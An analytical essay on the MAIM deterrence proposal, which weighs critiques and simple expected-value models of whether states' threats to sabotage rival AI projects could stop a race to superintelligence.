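Hendrycks and Khoja claim that states already have the means for such sabotage. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Most developers guard their secrets poorly, and the supply of the best chips is easy to interrupt. It is less clear whether governments already think this way. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the paper's companion piece in TIME, states only an expectation that threatened sabotage "will become the default regime". Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complain that the paper blurs predicting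 what states will do with advising what they should do.

The advice is to make the standoff more predictable. Governments would tell each other which projects they consider threats and in what order they would escalate. They would build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that look like preparation for a bid. They would also learn to tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, at first mainly by spying and later through inspections and chips that report their location.

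### What sabotage does to the value of racing

Let s be the chance that sabotage ends the project after the state has paid for it. The expected value of racing then falls from p × V − c to

(1 − s) × p × V − c.

In the first example of racing, p was 0.4, c was 10 and V, the value of winning, was 100, so racing was worth 30. A one in eight chance of sabotage lowers that to 25, so a state whose settlement is worth 25 would hold back if the chance were any higher. The chance of sabotage needed to deter racing rises quickly as V increases.

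| Value of winning | Chance of sabotage needed if restraint is worth 25 | Chance needed if restraint is worth nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5% | 75% |
| 200 | 56% | 87.5% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 97.5% |

The last column reflects an objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well risk sabotage. Under MAIM, however, restraint would usually benefit the state, because the same threat holds its rival back. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the threat is useful against a state that races anyway, since it forces that state to spend research money on protection.

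A racing state can lower s by dispersing or hardening its project. Suppose winning is worth 200 and a saboteur has an 80% chance of disabling any one site. Racing from a single site is then worth only 6, compared with 25 for restraint. If the state builds three sites, each able to finish the work alone, and attacks on them succeed or fail independently, the chance of stopping all three is 51% and racing is worth 29. But if the two extra sites add more than about 4 to the cost, the threat of sabotage deters racing again. Hardening a single site until an attack succeeds only half the time raises the value of racing by a similar amount, but it also adds to the cost.

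These calculations assume that sabotage ends the project. David Abecassis expects it only to cause delay in *Refining MAIM*, part of a MIRI series that does not speak for the whole institute. Developers can return to a saved copy of a model, and an attack is unlikely to reach all of their hardware. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other, but both kept advancing more slowly. If an attack is certain to succeed but only halves the chance of winning, from 0.4 to 0.2, racing for a prize of 200 is still worth 30.

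If China is seven months behind and sets the American project back by six while its own continues, the gap shrinks to one month. One reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's essay counts stealing a rival's model as a kind of sabotage because it also narrows the gap. A smaller gap could satisfy a government that fears military defeat, but not one that fears losing control of superintelligence, because two projects would then be close to building it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney also expects Washington to escalate if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own.

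### Acting before the capability exists

Nuclear retaliation punishes an attack that has already happened. The victim can see the missiles coming, knows who launched them and can count on enough of its own weapons surviving. A state sabotaging a rival's AI project has to act before superintelligence exists, based on a forecast of what the project will become.

Wildeford and Delaney find that MAIM clearly meets none of the conditions that make nuclear deterrence reliable. AI development has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch, a rival may be able to hide its progress, and nobody knows how well sabotage would work. They also doubt that a victim could identify who was behind an attack by AI, or that its means of striking back would survive.

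Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these critics wrongly judge sabotage by the standards of retaliation. Sabotage comes before any attack, so it doesn't matter whether the saboteur could survive one or identify its source. They compare it to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and they intend it to last only some years, until states can build a regime they can verify.

That answers the points about survival and identification, but it makes the other problems more serious, because a government that acts first may be mistaken, whereas one that retaliates knows what was done to it. Iran is also a mixed precedent, since inspectors lost access to the bombed sites as a result of the 2025 strikes.

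### Observing a rival without its consent

Without an agreement, each government has to rely on satellites and spies to monitor a rival's AI work. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), thinks this would leave large gaps in what governments can see, because new algorithms can matter as much as chips and data centres. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, even though the company was already publicly known. Arnold also thinks American spies have a harder task than Chinese ones, because American companies are poorly protected and Chinese companies work closely with a state that watches its own people.

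Spying can make matters worse. An agent who finds out how close a laboratory is to superintelligence has probably also learned something about how to build it. The laboratory's government may therefore treat monitoring as theft. It could also feed the spies false reports that make its project look less advanced.

Analysts can miss real bids for dominance and also mistake harmless projects for bids. Suppose one large AI project in twenty is a bid for dominance, and analysts recognise 80% of the bids but wrongly flag 10% of the harmless projects. About 70% of the flagged projects would then be harmless. A government that attacked every flagged project would launch more than two unnecessary attacks for each justified one, and would still miss a fifth of the real bids. Arnold fears that two governments in this position would each expect the other to strike and decide to strike first.

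Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that governments would spy on each other and worry in any case. Still, a government that has prepared its means of sabotage and publicly committed to using them can act on a false alarm much faster than one that has not. Clear communication would have to prevent more mistakes than this readiness causes.

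How long a rival has to act depends on how fast AI can improve itself. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence, while Abecassis notes that others think the transition could happen too quickly for anyone to respond. A rival that needed two months to notice and one to decide would have three months left to act if the transition took six months, but would find out only afterwards if it took three weeks.

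### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to prevent what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers. This is the most plausible way for a small lead to become decisive, and Hendrycks expects it to be visible and take months.

It has no clear starting date, though, because AI systems can take over research a little at a time. If they do 60% of a laboratory's work this spring and 65% by the summer, a rival would struggle to justify an attack over the extra 5%. Strategists call advancing in such small steps salami slicing. Abecassis adds that a model trained for ordinary programming also becomes better at AI research, and that developers can extend its abilities after training in ways they did not foresee.

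Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test them. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO's borders. NATO has never specified which incursions would lead it to shoot one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never do so. Governments could also clarify their limits in talks, and mild sabotage would serve as a warning before anything worse.

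In both examples, however, a government knows what it is doing. A pilot knows when he has crossed a border, and nobody shuts down a power grid as a side effect of improving a commercial product. An AI company can cross a vague line without intending to, because it cannot reliably predict what its next model will be able to do. To be safe, its government would have to keep companies well away from the line and give up much ordinary commercial progress.

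Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or the large data centres that house them, which a rival can see without reading anyone's code. Hendrycks and Khoja allow for something similar, saying that if automated research proved too late a warning, transparency measures could help states enforce earlier limits with a wider margin. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much useful AI to give up for a clearer line.

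### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Wildeford and Delaney argue against MAIM by citing America's warning that it might answer a damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The risk of nuclear retaliation gives China a strong reason not to launch such an attack on an American data centre. This is a problem for Hendrycks and Khoja, because a warning vague enough to deter attacks on the power grid should also deter attacks on data centres.

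China might get around this with sabotage too mild or too well hidden to provoke a nuclear response. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller agrees that threats of retaliation deter covert attacks poorly, but he points out that an attack small enough to conceal may also do less damage. The sabotage most able to stop a project therefore probably carries the greatest risk of war.

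A rough calculation shows what a Chinese leader would have to believe to order sabotage of an American superintelligence project. Suppose he sees a 35% chance that American superintelligence would end China's independence, and thinks sabotage would prevent this 60% of the time. Sabotage would then reduce the risk by 21 percentage points. If he considers nuclear war as bad as losing independence, he should order the sabotage only if he thinks the chance that it would start a nuclear war is below 21%. If he considers nuclear war three times as bad, the limit is 7%.

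Fearon, writing in the same volume, would start from a much lower figure than 35%. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly every nuclear weapon at once. The operation would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test beforehand, and the target could respond with decoys and better-protected communications. Fearon concludes that even very advanced AI would not free its owner from nuclear deterrence, so there is less reason to take extreme measures to stop a rival from getting it first. If the 35% were 5%, the same sabotage would remove only 3 points of risk, which would justify hardly any risk of nuclear war.

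But as Mueller stresses, a leader who wrongly expects to lose his nuclear deterrent may still strike. Leaders may also see less danger than Hendrycks does. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans develop advanced AI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. In that case, sabotage would only destroy what China hoped to copy.

Retaliation in kind would do little to restrain a state that is losing the race, because if both countries lose their data centres, the leader loses more. Mueller compares the exchange to trading a rook for an opponent's queen. The threat is therefore less mutual than its name suggests. Russia may have the strongest motive for sabotage because it has no comparable AI industry to lose, and a deal between Washington and Beijing would not bind it.

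Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American development by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that Washington will back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The figures are one analyst's judgements, and the second counts only delays that attacks cause. The estimate therefore leaves out the best outcome for MAIM, in which Washington believes the threat and holds back before anyone attacks. On the other hand, Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects Washington to escalate.

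### Staying vulnerable on purpose

MAIM works only as long as each side can damage the other's projects, so governments would have to leave their own projects vulnerable. According to Delaney, a government that supported MAIM would put its data centres in remote places and stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals could monitor the projects and stop them without missiles. A government that opposed MAIM would fortify its data centres, prepare to spread training over many sites and promise severe retaliation for any attack.

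Criminals and terrorists can exploit the same weak security as a foreign government. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want to keep dangerous AI away from such groups, but it is hard to see how a company could protect its model weights from everyone except the Chinese or American intelligence services. Building data centres in remote places does not create this problem, so that part of the advice is easier to defend.

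The threat also gives a racing state a reason to hide or hurry. Hendrycks and Khoja think that fortifying its data centres would slow the state down and reveal its intentions, which would justify a stronger response. But a government may fortify its data centres because someone has threatened to attack them, and from outside this looks much like preparation for a bid for dominance.

Some researchers at RAND propose the opposite approach. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to make the AI industry resilient enough that rivals would gain little from attacking it. They draw on the Cold War, when nuclear forces that could survive a first strike made both superpowers less eager to strike first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, similarly proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience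 in place of threats of preventive war.

In the formula, resilience lowers s. Neither side then has to fear that one attack will cripple it, which should make a crisis calmer. The drawback is that they can't count on stopping a rival that races. Resilience therefore suits governments that share Fearon's doubts about a decisive advantage. By accepting resilience, a government that thinks superintelligence would be fatal in anyone's hands would give up its last means of preventing superintelligence.

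### A substitute for an agreement, or its enforcement

Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal form of MAIM needs no treaty. It would be a poor replacement for one, because it would depend entirely on disputed red lines and whatever spies happened to find. Delaney thinks verification is crucial to whether such a standoff could last for years.

Hendrycks and Khoja see the threat of sabotage as a way to get governments to accept verification. States have little reason to open their data centres to inspectors now, but they might prefer inspections to a race in which each side keeps sabotaging the other. Abecassis objects that this is circular. A government can credibly threaten to punish only violations it can detect, but it is relying on the threat to get the transparency it needs to detect them. It would instead have to threaten targets it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or sites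 unrelated to AI. Abecassis likens this to blackmail, which states have reason to resist.

The problem is not fully circular, because satellites already reveal the largest data centres. A government could begin with a crude threat against those and offer to narrow it in return for inspections. But a crude threat puts much of the other country's commercial AI at risk, and Wildeford and Delaney warn that American politicians might portray any deal made under it as weakness. Fear of war could instead push Washington towards a settlement.

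Sabotage makes more sense as a way to enforce an agreement that both sides already want. The treaty would define what counts as a violation, and inspectors would supply better evidence than spies. Each side would also gain more from restraint, so a lower chance of sabotage would be enough to deter cheating. If one side broke out of the agreement and resuming the race would be too dangerous, limited sabotage might give the other side another credible response.

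Attacking a nuclear power would remain dangerous even if it had clearly violated an agreement. The United States and China could more plausibly join in threatening a weaker country outside the agreement than threaten each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed something similar in 2023, when he called for a moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

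A treaty could also adopt Abecassis's earlier lines. Sabotage would then delay a violator longer, because a new data centre takes months to build and an advanced chip factory takes years. But a treaty that forbade both would take away much of what a removal agreement would, and the two governments would have the same reasons to refuse it.
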